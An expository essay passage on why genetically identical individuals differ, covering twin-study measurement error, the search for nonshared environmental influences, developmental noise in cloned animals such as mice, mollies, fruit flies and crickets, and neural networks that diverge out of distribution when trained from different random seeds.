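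The 0.07 applies only to people with an average genetic tendency toward conservatism, so it doesn't show that error produced nearly all of the difference between twins. In the model, nonshared variance rises steeply with that tendency, reaching about 0.44 at one standard deviation toward the conservative end. Averaged over everyone, it is about 0.38, or roughly a third of the total, almost the same share as in the simple totals.

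The exact figures deserve little weight because the two analyses use different scales, and the variances at the average genotype imply a heritability of 0.54, whereas Schwabe and colleagues report 0.43. The steep rise toward the conservative end also disappeared when they used simple totals. Their results are good evidence that the questionnaire is flawed, but not good evidence that identical twins are nearly alike in conservatism.

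### The search for experiences that matter

Measurement error doesn't explain all the differences between identical twins, so researchers have also looked for causes in the twins' lives. In a 1976 book on 850 pairs of twins, John Loehlin and Robert Nichols asked, for example, whether identical twins whose parents dressed them alike grew up to have more similar personalities. According to Tellegen and colleagues, the results were essentially negative. Loehlin and Nichols concluded that the environment mattered a great deal, but that its effects seemed to "operate almost randomly" with respect to the influences psychologists usually considered important.

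In 1987, the psychologists Robert Plomin and Denise Daniels proposed a program for finding these influences. *Nonshared environment* (Plomin, 2024) describes the program and its outcome. The candidates were birth order, relationships between siblings, differences in how parents treat their children, and friends and teachers outside the home. Accidents and illnesses were also possible influences, but they were harder to study systematically.

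Plomin and Daniels proposed three steps for testing whether something such as parenting makes siblings differ. Researchers should show that parents treat their children differently from one another, that these differences are correlated with differences in how the children turn out, and that the correlation remains after controlling for genes. The last step is necessary because a child may be difficult partly for genetic reasons, and parents may be stricter in response.

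If a mother is harsher toward one identical twin and that twin also behaves worse, inherited genes cannot explain the link. But the harshness may still be a reaction to the bad behavior.

Turkheimer and Waldron (2000), in *Nonshared environment*, reviewed what researchers had found by then. They combined 43 papers on personality, behavioral adjustment and cognitive ability. Gidziela, Malanchini and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the influence of non-shared environment (NSE) on symptoms of behaviour problems*, summarize the effect sizes. Each is a share of the variance in the differences between siblings:

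| Measured influence | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Birth order and age gaps | 1 percent |
| Different treatment by parents | 2 percent |
| Different behavior between siblings | 2 percent |
| Different peers or teachers | 5 percent |

Gidziela and colleagues give a combined figure of 13 percent, although the four categories add up to only 10. The effects were about half as large in studies that controlled for genes. They are at least halved again when expressed as shares of the total variance, because differences between siblings make up only part of it. So all the measured influences together account for roughly 3 percent of the total variance.

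Some studies of identical twins found much stronger links, but these depended on who answered the questions. In one study of five-year-olds, the difference in mothers' negativity toward the two twins correlated with the difference in the twins' antisocial behavior at 0.49 when mothers rated the behavior and at 0.17 when teachers did. These correlations correspond to 24 percent and 3 percent of shared variance. A mother who is annoyed with one twin may report both more negative feelings toward that child and worse behavior, creating a link that would not appear in teachers' ratings.

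Gidziela and colleagues made one of the most thorough attempts to find the missing influences. They used data on up to 4,039 pairs of twins born in England and Wales between 1994 and 1996. Parents had answered hundreds of questions about each twin's surroundings, covering early adversity, parents' feelings and discipline, and the classroom. The researchers combined the most predictive answers into one score for each stage of childhood, then tested how well these scores predicted hyperactivity, conduct problems, emotional problems and trouble with peers at later ages, up to 21.

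When parents rated hyperactivity and conduct problems at 21, the combined scores from preschool, childhood and adolescence predicted 4.7 percent of the nonshared variance, or 2.0 percent of the total. When the twins rated themselves, the figures were 0.3 percent and 0.2 percent. The same scores predicted 5 percent of the total variance in the twins' own ratings through genetic effects. A link between a child's surroundings and later behavior can therefore be mostly genetic even when it looks like an effect of upbringing.

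The study was better suited to detecting differences between families than differences between twins. Nonshared influences accounted for only 8 percent of the variance in the preschool score, 23 percent in the childhood score and 14 percent in the adolescent score, which means parents described their two children's surroundings as largely the same. One twin's best friend, first love or favorite teacher could have had a large effect without appearing in these scores. Gidziela and colleagues caution that their results apply to the normal range of homes, not to severe neglect or abuse.

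### What the search leaves out about values

Almost all of this research concerns behavior problems, mental illness, personality or ability, so it is weak evidence about why one identical twin is religious and the other is not.

There are reasons to expect experience to matter more for values than for behavior problems. Gidziela and colleagues found that the shared environment accounted for only 2 or 3 percent of the variance in self-rated and parent-rated behavior problems, and for none in teachers' ratings. Several of the twin and adoption studies of attitudes, however, found a substantial influence of parents or the home. People can learn a religion or a political ideology from others, but they cannot learn hyperactivity that way. If parents can influence attitudes other than through genes, then spouses, colleagues and preachers presumably can too. Identical twins usually marry different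 people and work in different places, so these influences could make their values differ.

*The Relationship Between Educational Attainment and Right-Wing Authoritarianism* (2026) is a rare study that applies the twin design to an attitude. More educated people tend to be less authoritarian, but their genes or childhood homes might explain both. Comparing twins with different amounts of schooling rules out many of these explanations. If education itself reduces authoritarianism, the twin with more schooling should usually be less authoritarian. But whatever led that twin to stay in school longer might also have made them less authoritarian.

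Large single events do not seem to be the main reason identical twins differ, at least in depression. Plomin describes a study in which Kenneth Kendler and Lisa Halberstadt interviewed pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had had major depression. Only one pair attributed the difference to a single event, a motorcycle accident in adolescence, although the interviewers had expected to find more such cases. Single events might matter more for values, since religious conversions sometimes follow one dramatic experience, but finding out would take a similar study of twins whose values differ.

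### The case for chance

In 1987, Plomin and Daniels suspected that their search might fail because the important influences might be "unsystematic, idiosyncratic, or serendipitous events", a possibility they called the "gloomy prospect". Turkheimer later concluded that the gloomy prospect was true. Plomin now largely agrees, but finds it less gloomy than he once did.

Plomin's argument in the 2024 paper is about mental illness and related traits. Nonshared influences, including measurement error, account for about half of the variance, but after 30 years of research, measured experiences explain only 1 to 2 percent. Animals with the same genes also differ when they grow up in nearly identical laboratory conditions. Plomin therefore suggests that much of what makes identical twins differ is real but random. By "random" he means unpredictable. Such influences may have ordinary physical causes,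 and their effects may last for years.

One source of such randomness is developmental noise, which is random variation in how a body and brain grow even when genes and surroundings are the same. A genome is too small to specify the position of every cell. Instead, it sets up processes that build tissues, and the results depend partly on chance. For example, a growing nerve fiber may reach one neighboring cell slightly before another and connect to it. Identical twins have different fingerprints for similar reasons. Slate Star Codex gives an example from the brain: when one identical twin is left-handed, the other is left-handed only about a fifth of the time.

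This idea is much older than the search for nonshared experiences. In 1918 the statistician Ronald Fisher already allowed for random effects on the growing body. In 1990 Klaus Gärtner, who studied laboratory animals, proposed a "third component" of variation besides genes and environment. Breeders had tried for 30 years to make such animals uniform by controlling both, with limited success. Peter Molenaar and colleagues suggested that a third source of variation could be nonlinear processes in development, in which a tiny early difference can grow into a large one later. Outcomes could then diverge even if genes and surroundings differed little or not at all.

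One mechanism Plomin discusses is chance differences in brain wiring. The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman predicted in 1987 that identical twins' brains would be wired differently and that this would affect how their brains function. Such differences are the most direct way for chance to affect behavior, but also among the hardest to test, since researchers cannot observe most of the connections in a living person's brain.

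Identical twins may also differ because of epigenetic changes, which alter the activity of genes but not the DNA sequence. The best-studied kind involves methyl groups, small chemical tags that attach to DNA. Across hundreds of thousands of sites where these tags can attach, the average correlation between identical twins is only 0.14. This leaves plenty of room for differences, but they need not all come from chance, because a person's surroundings and habits can also change the tags. Slate Star Codex says that invoking epigenetics seems to be "passing the buck", since something must have made the twins' tags differ.

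Plomin's final, psychological suggestion is that two people can experience the same event differently, because the brain interprets what it sees and hears in light of what it expects. One twin might find a sermon moving while the other finds it manipulative. Plomin calls this nonshared experience, to distinguish it from nonshared events. It could be important for values, but he acknowledges that it is hard to show such differences in perception begin at random. They might instead come from earlier conversations, friendships or books.

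### Genetic differences between identical twins

Identical twins start with the same DNA, but cells make copying errors when they divide. An error in one twin's early embryo can end up in many of that twin's cells and in none of the other's. Plomin cites an estimate that identical twins differ by five early mutations on average. A Slate Star Codex post from eight years earlier cites a study that put the number of early genetic differences at about 359. The two studies presumably counted different things.

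Even the larger number is small compared with the several million inherited DNA differences that underlie heritability. Thousands of those differences influence a typical psychological trait, each very slightly. A few hundred random mutations, most of them probably irrelevant, would therefore rarely alter an attitude. A single harmful mutation could transform one twin's life, but such mutations are too rare to explain why twins in general disagree about politics.

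Mutations also accumulate throughout life. Each one affects only the cell where it arises and that cell's descendants, so a late mutation usually reaches a small part of the body. In the brains of people with autism, researchers have found an excess of such mutations in DNA that helps regulate genes in neurons. Studies of identical twins in which only one twin has a disorder have had less success, partly because they mostly use blood samples. Mutations are probably the least promising of Plomin's mechanisms for explaining ordinary differences in values.

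### Why a failed search does not show that noise is the cause

Researchers may have failed to find important experiences because many small experiences, rather than noise, cause the differences. If 1,000 unrelated experiences contributed equally and together explained every difference between identical twins, each would account for 0.1 percent of the variance in those differences, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.03. Researchers would need about 7,800 pairs of identical twins for an 80 percent chance of detecting a particular experience, even if they measured it perfectly. That is nearly twice as many pairs as Gidziela and colleagues had, and theirs included fraternal twins.

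Genetics went through something similar. Researchers first looked for single genes with large effects on behavior and found almost none that other studies could confirm. Much larger studies later showed that thousands of DNA differences contribute, each with a tiny effect. Gidziela and colleagues think research on experience may still be at the earlier stage. They argue that scientists should not accept the gloomy prospect until they have exhausted other explanations.

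Plomin, who co-wrote the paper, accepted in 2024 that many small experiences are a possible explanation, but he expected them to be harder to find than genes. DNA gives researchers a finite list of places to search, and no such list exists for experiences. The effects of genes also mostly add up, whereas the effect of one experience may depend on another. A philosophy course might weaken one student's faith only because a friend had died the year before. Researchers who studied courses and bereavements separately could miss their combined effect.

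Combining many measures should still help explain the differences. If researchers measured 100 of the 1,000 imaginary experiences well, they would explain 10 percent of the differences, even without identifying which experiences mattered. The small percentages that Gidziela and colleagues found are therefore evidence against a large role for the aspects of home and school that parents notice, but much weaker evidence against a large role for experiences that parents never hear about.

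Chance and experience may also be hard to separate, even in principle. Suppose that chance in the wiring of the brain leaves one twin a little more uneasy in crowds. She avoids the church youth group that her sister joins, and ten years later only the sister is religious. The youth group influenced the sister's beliefs, but a small biological accident determined which twin joined. A study of the twins' experiences would attribute their religious difference to the group, while a perfect record of both brains would also show the earlier difference in wiring.

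According to Plomin, nonshared influences on personality correlate at about 0.50 when measured five years apart in adulthood, so the differences they produce partly last and partly change. An accident of brain wiring before birth could explain the lasting part but would not by itself explain the changes. New experiences, continuing biological noise and measurement error could all contribute to those. Comparable figures for political and religious attitudes would show how much of the difference between twins in these attitudes is stable enough to come from early development.

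Plomin has since repeated his argument to a wider audience in two papers, neither of which is about values. In *What clinicians should know about the contribution of modern behavioral genetics*, Plomin and Vassos (2025) tell psychiatrists that life experiences are "more a matter of chance than choice". They call randomness a "radical possibility" and rely on the same failed search, without new evidence for a biological source. In *Nurture and Nonshared Environment in Cognitive Development*, Plomin and Kawakami (2025) discuss cognitive ability and school achievement, which many researchers regard as exceptions because the shared environment seems to matter more for them.

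### How much of the difference in attitudes could be noise?

Developmental noise can explain at most the lasting difference between identical twins that remains after correction for measurement error. For authoritarianism, that limit is 12 to 14 percent of the corrected variance in the two German studies. Noise therefore cannot be a major source of the differences among people in that attitude, unless the corrections also removed much real variation. For social dominance, the limit is 34 to 37 percent. The Minnesota figures for religiosity and traditionalism suggest a limit of about 40 percent, but with a wide margin of error.

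Experience must account for some of the remaining variance in attitudes, but nobody has measured how much. Developmental noise could account for most of the remaining variance in social dominance or religiosity, or very little of it. The claim that noise explains much of what remains is therefore plausible but unproven. The strongest evidence for it comes from animals, whose surroundings researchers can control far more closely than those of human twins.

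## Experiments on genetically identical animals

In a laboratory, researchers can raise dozens of genetically identical animals with the same food, light and temperature from birth, and film each one all day. They can therefore separate developmental noise from experience much better than they can by studying twins.

Some animal species clone themselves, producing genetically identical offspring. Breeders can also mate brothers with sisters for 20 or more generations, until all the animals in a strain carry almost the same DNA. Embryologists can make identical twins by splitting an early embryo in two.

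A twin correlation is of little use in a population of clones, where every animal is as closely related to one as to another. Most of these experiments instead report repeatability, the share of the variation in a behavior that comes from lasting differences between individuals:

repeatability = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + variance within individuals)

Suppose researchers time ten mice running through a tunnel every day for a week. If the same mice are always the fastest, repeatability is close to 1. If every mouse is fast on some days and slow on others, it is close to 0. *Genetic and environmental sources of behavioural individuality* (Sweep, Royauté and Dochtermann, 2026) points out that if lasting differences came only from genes and surroundings, repeatability should approach 0 among clones raised in the same conditions, but in many experiments it does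 not.

### Guinea pig coats and split embryos

In 1920 the geneticist Sewall Wright published a study of color patches on guinea pigs' coats. *Epidemiology, epigenetics and the 'Gloomy Prospect'* (Davey Smith, 2011) reproduces figures from a later paper by Wright and his student Herman Chase. In ordinary guinea pigs, heredity accounted for 40 percent of the variance in coat pattern, and influences that littermates did not share accounted for 52 percent. In an inbred strain, heredity accounted for none of the variance and unshared influences for 89 percent.

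The figure would be higher in the inbred strain even if chance had no stronger effect there. Removing the 40 percent of variance due to heredity leaves 60 percent, and the same unshared variance would make up 52/60, or 87 percent, of that. Measurement error does not explain the higher figure, because Wright and Chase graded the coats independently and largely agreed.

Klaus Gärtner, who proposed the "third component" of variation, spent two decades studying traits such as body weight in rats, mice and cattle. To separate the effects of genes from those of the womb, he split eight-cell embryos in half. He placed both halves of some embryos in one foster mother and divided the halves of others between two foster mothers. According to Plomin, mouse twins that developed in different wombs were as alike as those that had shared one.

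The twins still differed. Leao, Duque and Dietrich (2024), in *What makes each of us unique?*, report that genes and shared surroundings did not explain 70 to 80 percent of the variance in body weight. *Reduced levels of two modifiers of epigenetic gene silencing, Dnmt3a and Trim28* attributes the other 20 to 30 percent in inbred mice to the environment after birth. Gärtner found that moving animals into the wild, where conditions vary far more than in a laboratory, did not make them more varied.

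These results make it unlikely that differences between mothers explain much of the variation in weight. They don't rule out smaller differences inside one womb, where one embryo may lie in a better position than another. A commentary on Gärtner's work, *The presence of bifurcations as a ‘third component of individual differences’* (2012), adds that some differences should always remain because nobody can control an experiment completely. Weight is also very different from behavior, so results for one may not apply to the other.

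### Mice that share an enclosure

The best-known experiment on behavior is by Freund and colleagues (2013), whose paper appears with annotations in Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd*. They put 40 four-week-old inbred female mice into one large enclosure with several levels, connecting tubes and nesting boxes. Each mouse carried a radio tag, and 20 antennas tracked its movements for three months.

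The researchers measured how evenly each mouse spread its time over the enclosure. A mouse that visited every area equally scored high, and one that stayed around one nest scored low even if it ran around a lot there. The mice's scores differed slightly at first, but by the end their variance had risen 22-fold.

That figure exaggerates the change because the score was a running total over four periods. Even if every mouse had kept the same habits throughout, its total would have grown fourfold and the variance between mice sixteenfold. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* provides better evidence of growing differences, from a later experiment that used separate averages for four blocks of 21 nights. Its 38 mice also became less alike. Some kept exploring the whole enclosure for 12 weeks, while others gradually settled into a smaller part of it.

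Freund's team also counted new nerve cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. Mice that roamed more widely had more new cells. The correlation was 0.46, so roaming accounted for about a fifth of the variance in new cells. Exploring may stimulate the growth of new cells, or mice with more new cells may explore more. The researchers suggest that both happen, so that a small initial difference leads one mouse to explore a little further, and what it finds changes its brain and later behavior.

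Mice that share an enclosure still experience different environments, though. Each mouse lives with 39 others, and if one claims the best nest, the rest are left with worse ones. In *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality*, genetically identical mice living in a group also became less alike, including in how much time they spent alone.

The mice may also have differed before the experiment began. Freund's team took them from as many litters as possible, so they had different mothers. *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* reports that even inbred mothers differ in how they care for their pups, and that the pups' behavior and growth of new nerve cells vary with that care. Remaining genetic differences are a less likely cause, since Freund's team estimated that new mutations would change only 8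 to 12 single letters in the whole genome.

### Clonal fish raised alone

The Amazon molly, a small freshwater fish, avoids several of these problems. All Amazon mollies are female. They need to mate with a male of a related species to start a pregnancy, but their young are clones of the mother. The young need no care, so researchers can put each one in its own tank on the day it is born.

In *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* (2022), Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues tracked 26 clonal mollies from eight mothers. A camera above each tank took a picture every three seconds, 11 hours a day, for ten weeks, producing more than 900,000 pictures of each fish.

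On the first day of life, the repeatability of swimming speed from hour to hour was already 0.65 (plausible range 0.48 to 0.80). Fish that swam faster in the first week also tended to swim faster in the tenth, so the first-day differences probably didn't arise only because some fish took longer than others to recover from the move to a new tank. The differences between individuals gradually widened, and neither body size nor the identity of the mother explained them.

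Laskowski and colleagues concluded that much of the difference probably arose before birth, through developmental noise, epigenetic changes, or something the mothers passed on. But they acknowledged that the fish may have had different experiences in the few hours between birth and the move to their tanks.

A larger experiment from the same laboratory has since complicated this result. In *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) followed 107 mollies from 13 mothers for four weeks, dividing each brood between two sets of tanks. One set shared water with a tank holding a predatory fish, so the young mollies could smell the predator but not see it. Twice a week the predator ate a small fish, which released alarm chemicals into the water.

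The mollies that smelled the predator swam more slowly and stayed closer to shelter than those in clean water, but they differed from one another just as much. They should have become more alike if danger leaves only one good way to behave. In both groups, repeatability started low and rose over the four weeks.

The surprise was how much the mother mattered for one behavior and how little for the other:

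| Source of variation | Swimming speed | Time near shelter |
|---|---|---|
| Which mother the fish had | 66 percent | 2 percent |
| Lasting differences between individual fish | 6 percent | 27 percent |

The rest is variation within individual fish. The mothers were clones of one another and had lived in similar conditions. A mother's swimming speed did not predict that of her young, so the researchers suspect that mothers affected their young's swimming through hormones, nutrients in the egg or inherited epigenetic changes. As in Gärtner's experiments on weight, mothers had no detectable effect on body size.

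The 2022 figure of 0.65 may therefore include differences between mothers that a study of 26 fish was too small to separate. Gallagher and colleagues give this as a likely reason why their repeatability for speed, with the mother's effect removed, stayed below 0.2 for three weeks. The lower row of the table is more relevant to a comparison with human twins, who share a mother and a pregnancy.

Because the predator did not change how much individuals differed, Gallagher and colleagues also argue that individuality must begin before birth. That is weak evidence, since one kind of stress might leave differences unchanged wherever they came from. The mothers' effect on speed is stronger evidence, but it concerns differences between families.

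### Odor preference and the wiring of the fly brain

Genetically identical fruit flies also differ in their preferences, which are closer to values than swimming speed is. In *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila*, Churgin, Lavrentovich and colleagues (2025) put each fly alone in a tunnel with a different unpleasant odor at each end. Over three minutes, some flies spent more time near one odor and some near the other.

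The researchers then looked for the difference in the flies' brains. Receptor neurons respond to an odor and pass the signal to projection neurons, which carry it deeper into the brain. The flies had a gene that made one of these two groups glow when active, so the researchers could record the response to each odor with a microscope.

Responses in the projection neurons, but not in the receptor neurons, predicted which odor a fly preferred. Churgin and colleagues derived a formula from 47 flies and tested it on 22 others. Across all 69 flies, it explained about 20 percent of the variance in preference. They estimate that it would explain 46 percent if behavior and brain activity were stable and perfectly measured, with a plausible range of 6 to 90 percent.

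The differences between flies seemed to arise somewhere between the two groups of neurons. In another 53 flies, the density of a protein found at the connections where receptor neurons pass on their signals explained about 9 percent of the variance in preference. A computer model with 3,062 neurons produced realistic differences between flies when the researchers added random variation at these connections, but not when they added it elsewhere in the circuit.

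The flies' odor preferences probably came before their experience in the test. A fly that lingers at one end smells more of that odor, which could have changed its brain. To check, Churgin and colleagues gave 27 new flies the odor sequences that earlier flies had encountered. The new flies' brain responses did not reflect which sequence they had received.

Other insect studies suggest how chance could produce such differences. Leao and colleagues describe work on cloned grasshoppers whose genes determined whether certain neurons connected to their targets, but not how many connections they made. In fruit flies, the number of neurons in one part of the visual system varies from 22 to 68, and an imbalance between the left and right sides predicts how well a fly heads toward an object. When researchers bred from the most extreme flies, the offspring still showed the full range of behavior, whereas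 hidden genetic differences would have shifted them toward their parents.

Identical human twins may therefore not have exactly the same inborn likes and dislikes either. A genome can make an odor unpleasant without fixing how unpleasant it is compared with another odor. If the same is true of how humans respond to company, novelty or shame, twins start life with similar but not identical reward functions.

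### The same shock for every fly

*Learning is a fundamental source of individuality* (Manna, Brea and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when genetically identical animals learn from the same punishment, whereas Churgin's flies did not have to learn anything.

The flies came from 88 inbred lines descended from wild flies, with 64 flies from each line. Each fly walked in its own Y-shaped maze. Sixty-four mazes lay side by side on a computer screen, which colored the floor of one arm of each maze green and the other two blue. The flies explored freely for three minutes before a 20-minute test began.

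Half of the flies in each line received a mild shock from the floor whenever they had fully entered the green arm, and the shock stopped once they had fully entered a blue one. The other half saw the same colors but received no shocks. Because all 64 flies took the test at once, a change in temperature or a vibration in the room would have affected both groups.

A fly's score was the share of time it spent in the green arm, which would be a third if it wandered at random. Unshocked flies averaged 29.9 percent and shocked flies averaged 23.3 percent. A mutant with poor memory barely improved, which suggests that the ordinary flies were learning and not just running from each shock.

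Manna and colleagues then compared how scores varied within each line. The usual measure, variance, shows how wide a spread is but not its shape. Scores might cluster around one value, split into two camps or spread evenly, and all three patterns can have the same variance. To compare shapes, the researchers took the range from the lowest to the highest score in a group, divided it into ten equal bins and calculated the entropy:

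entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₁₀ log p₁₀)

Here p₁ is the share of flies in the first bin, p₂ the share in the second, and so on, and empty bins add nothing. If a group of 32 flies has 30 in one middle bin and one in each end bin, the entropy is about 0.4 bits (with logarithms to base 2). If the flies are spread evenly over all ten bins, it is about 3.3 bits. Because the bins are fitted to each group's own range, the entropy doesn't depend on the group's average score or the width of its spread.

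Shocks changed the shape of the spread by different amounts in different lines. Most lines had a roughly bell-shaped spread without shocks, but more of them had lopsided or uneven patterns with shocks. Entropy calculated on a fixed scale, which does reflect width, was also higher among the shocked flies. A line's variability without shocks was only weakly correlated with its variability with them (0.23 across the 88 lines).

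The shape measure is noisy, however, because about 30 flies per group is not many for ten bins, and the two most extreme flies determine the position of every bin. When Manna and colleagues compared flies of the same line that had grown up in separate vials, with only about 16 in each group, their shapes differed more, on average, than the shapes of different lines did. But this difference between vials was no larger among shocked flies than among the others, so uneven rearing doesn't explain the effect of the shocks.

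### How one early shock can matter

The researchers traced part of the divergence to the first moments of the test. A fly that happened to start in the green arm received a shock immediately, while a fly that started in a blue arm received its first shock only after it chose to enter the green one.

The starting arm soon stopped affecting the choices of flies that received no shocks, but it influenced shocked flies for many of their first 50 choices. Its influence lasted longest in flies that initially favored green but went on to learn well, because their early preference conflicted with what the shocks taught them. Each choice affected what a fly experienced next, which in turn affected its later choices. This is path dependence, meaning that the result depends on accidents along the way as well as on the rule and the surroundings. The starting arm was not purely accidental, though, because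 some lines were more likely than others to begin on green.

To compare the influence of genes, earlier life and learning, Manna and colleagues built simulated flies. Each simulated fly chose how long to stay in an arm and whether to turn left or right on leaving it. If a turn led to a shock, the fly became less likely to make that turn from the same arm again, which is a simple form of reinforcement learning. The researchers fitted four versions of the model to the real flies' choices:

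| Version | What it leaves out | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | Nothing | Best |
| No learning | Lasting effects of shocks and colors | Second |
| No genetics | Differences between lines | Third |
| No individuality | Differences within a line before the test | Worst |

Learning therefore mattered less than genes or whatever had happened to the flies before the test, and in some lines it hardly seemed to matter at all. But simulated flies reproduced the uneven patterns of scores and the way behavior changed during the test only if they learned from the shocks, not if they merely reacted to them. This helps to answer the objection that luck could explain the patterns, since shocked flies made fewer choices (about 63 each, compared with 89) and a score based on fewer choices depends more on luck.

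In the full model, all flies of one line learned at the same rate and differed only in their initial habits, such as how long they tended to stay in an arm. Giving each fly its own learning rate did not improve the model enough to justify the added complexity. So the same learning rule and the same punishment can make individuals that start out slightly different diverge in new ways.

Manna and colleagues call learning a "fundamental" driver of individuality, but its effect was the smallest of those they compared. They also could not fully separate learning from sensitivity to pain. Flies whose walking speed changed more when the shocks began did not score differently, but the researchers could have missed a more complicated relationship. The test also lasted only 20 minutes, and the flies might have become more alike again once they had all learned to avoid the shock.

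### How much genes still matter

Experiments on clones can make genes look unimportant because they remove genetic differences. Sweep and colleagues compared inbred crickets with outbred ones, which came from a large population that mated at random and still differed genetically from one another. They recorded how far each of 238 crickets walked in an empty arena in 220 seconds and tested most of them two or three times.

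The variance between individuals was about three times as large among the outbred crickets as among the inbred ones. Repeatability was 0.41 in the outbred crickets and 0.15 in the inbred ones. In three of the five inbred lines, lasting differences between individuals were close to zero.

The other two inbred lines still had about half as much variance between individuals as the outbred crickets. Sweep and colleagues could not tell whether these lines were more prone to developmental noise, had accidentally interbred with other crickets, or had lived in less uniform conditions. One of these two lines was the only line tested in winter, when the laboratory air is driest.

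The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers had collected the data for another purpose and had only one outbred line, of 50 crickets. The inbred and outbred crickets also descended from different wild populations. The variance among the inbred crickets could plausibly have been between zero and twice the estimate. A large genetic effect is likely, but "three times" is a rough figure.

Sweep and colleagues suggest that strong individuality without genetic differences may be peculiar to species that clone themselves. A molly cannot produce genetically varied young, so it might benefit from having young that vary for other reasons, since some of them would then suit whatever conditions arise. The mice and flies are harder to explain this way because both species reproduce sexually. They may have differed more than the crickets because researchers measured different behaviors, and the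 mice may also have differed more because they lived together for months in a complicated environment.

Like the cricket results, the fly results indicate that genes are important, since leaving out differences between lines made the simulations much worse. Yet when Manna and colleagues trained a neural network to identify a fly's line from its behavior, it was right only 3.4 percent of the time, compared with 1.1 percent for guessing. Genes can therefore shift a line's average behavior considerably without being much help in predicting how a single fly will behave.

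### From avoiding a shock to having values

None of these animals had anything like a religion or a political opinion. Swimming speed and roaming are habits, and even a preference between two odors doesn't involve any idea of what is good or important.

The fly experiment comes closest to testing whether one reward function can produce different values, but it did not test this directly. All of the shocked flies presumably wanted to avoid the shock, and their scores measured how well they did so. Similarly, two people can both want to save money but save different amounts.

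A difference in what the flies had learned to avoid would be more revealing. In the main experiment the green arm stayed in the same place, so a fly could learn to avoid either the color or the location and receive the same shocks. Moving the green light to another arm afterward would show which of the two each fly had learned to avoid, much as researchers test artificial agents by moving a goal after training. Manna and colleagues ran other tests in which the colors moved, and flies learned in those as well. They reported how well the flies did, but not whether identical flies had learned different things from the same training.

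We can't infer the size of the effect in humans from any of these figures either. Even in the same fish, lasting individual differences accounted for 6 percent of the variance in one behavior and 27 percent in another. A human brain has vastly more neurons than a fly's, so random differences in single connections might largely cancel out. But differences might also grow in people, because one early choice can lead to another over decades, and because people can choose their friends, work and beliefs far more freely than a fly can choose among three arms of a maze.

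Leao and colleagues propose studying the nine-banded armadillo, which normally gives birth to identical quadruplets that shared one placenta. Researchers could raise two of the four in one setting and two in another, which would help show how much later experience adds to the differences already present at birth. The armadillo is also a mammal, and its brain develops more like a human's than a fly's brain does.

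## Networks trained on the same data from different random seeds

Suppose a network learns to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. In the valid training examples, the brackets are properly nested. In the invalid ones, the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ. Two rules fit all of these examples. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point when the string is read from left to right.

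| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule |
|---|---|---|
| (()) | valid | valid |
|() | valid | valid |
| (() | invalid | invalid |
|)( | valid | invalid |

The first three strings could appear in training, but the fourth could not, because the rules give it different labels. Two networks with different seeds could therefore get every training example and every new example of the same kind right, and still classify the fourth string differently.

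In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training recipe underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on new examples from the same source as the training data. These networks may still behave differently out of distribution, meaning on inputs unlike those in training.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from the more familiar problem of networks learning misleading cues from their training data. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had made around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the training labels, so any well-trained network should use them, whatever its seed, and fail in the same way on unmarked skin. When the training recipe is underspecified, however, the failures differ from run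 to run. The researchers found such differences in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

A model with only two weights shows how a seed can determine the outcome. The model computes a × x₁ + b × x₂. In training, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and the right answer is their common value, so any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Because the inputs are equal, every correction changes a and b by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. A run that starts with a = 0.3 and b = −0.1 ends with a = 0.7 and b = 0.3. A second run that starts with a = −0.1 and b = 0.3 ends with a = 0.3 and b = 0.7. For a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first run gives 0.7 and the second gives 0.3.

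Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights a little at each step, would remove this difference. Both runs would end with nearly equal weights and give almost the same answer, about 0.5. So even when the data don't determine the answer, whether the seed matters can depend on other parts of the training setup.

### A hundred copies of BERT

The best-known demonstration used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same copy of BERT 100 times, each time training it further on the narrower task of judging whether one sentence implies another. The seed determined only the starting weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

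On new examples of the same kind, every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On average, two runs gave the same answer to 93 percent of the examples.

McCoy and colleagues then used a test designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. But "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, where the subject and object swap places, the networks' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so a network that scores 0 is applying the shortcut every time.

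Most of the variation was in one of the test's six main categories, the one that required attention to word order. The runs were reasonably consistent on the other five, including those for two other shortcuts.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding about the same networks. All possible weight settings can be pictured as a landscape in which height represents error and training moves a network downhill. The networks that handled word order relatively well were in one valley, and those that relied on the shortcut were in another. This suggests that the seeds led to two kinds of solution, rather than to different degrees of the same one.

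### Counting or nesting

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, studied the bracket task with 270 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) gives a longer account. The researchers used 18 designs that differed in number of layers, layer width and weight decay. They trained each design with every combination of five sets of starting weights and three data orders, so the 15 networks of each design differed only in seed.

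All of the networks classified at least 99 percent of familiar strings correctly. The researchers then gave them 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an improper order. Sixty-six networks accepted every string, as the counting rule requires. Another 28 rejected at least 90 percent, which is close to what the nesting rule requires. Many of the others fell in between.

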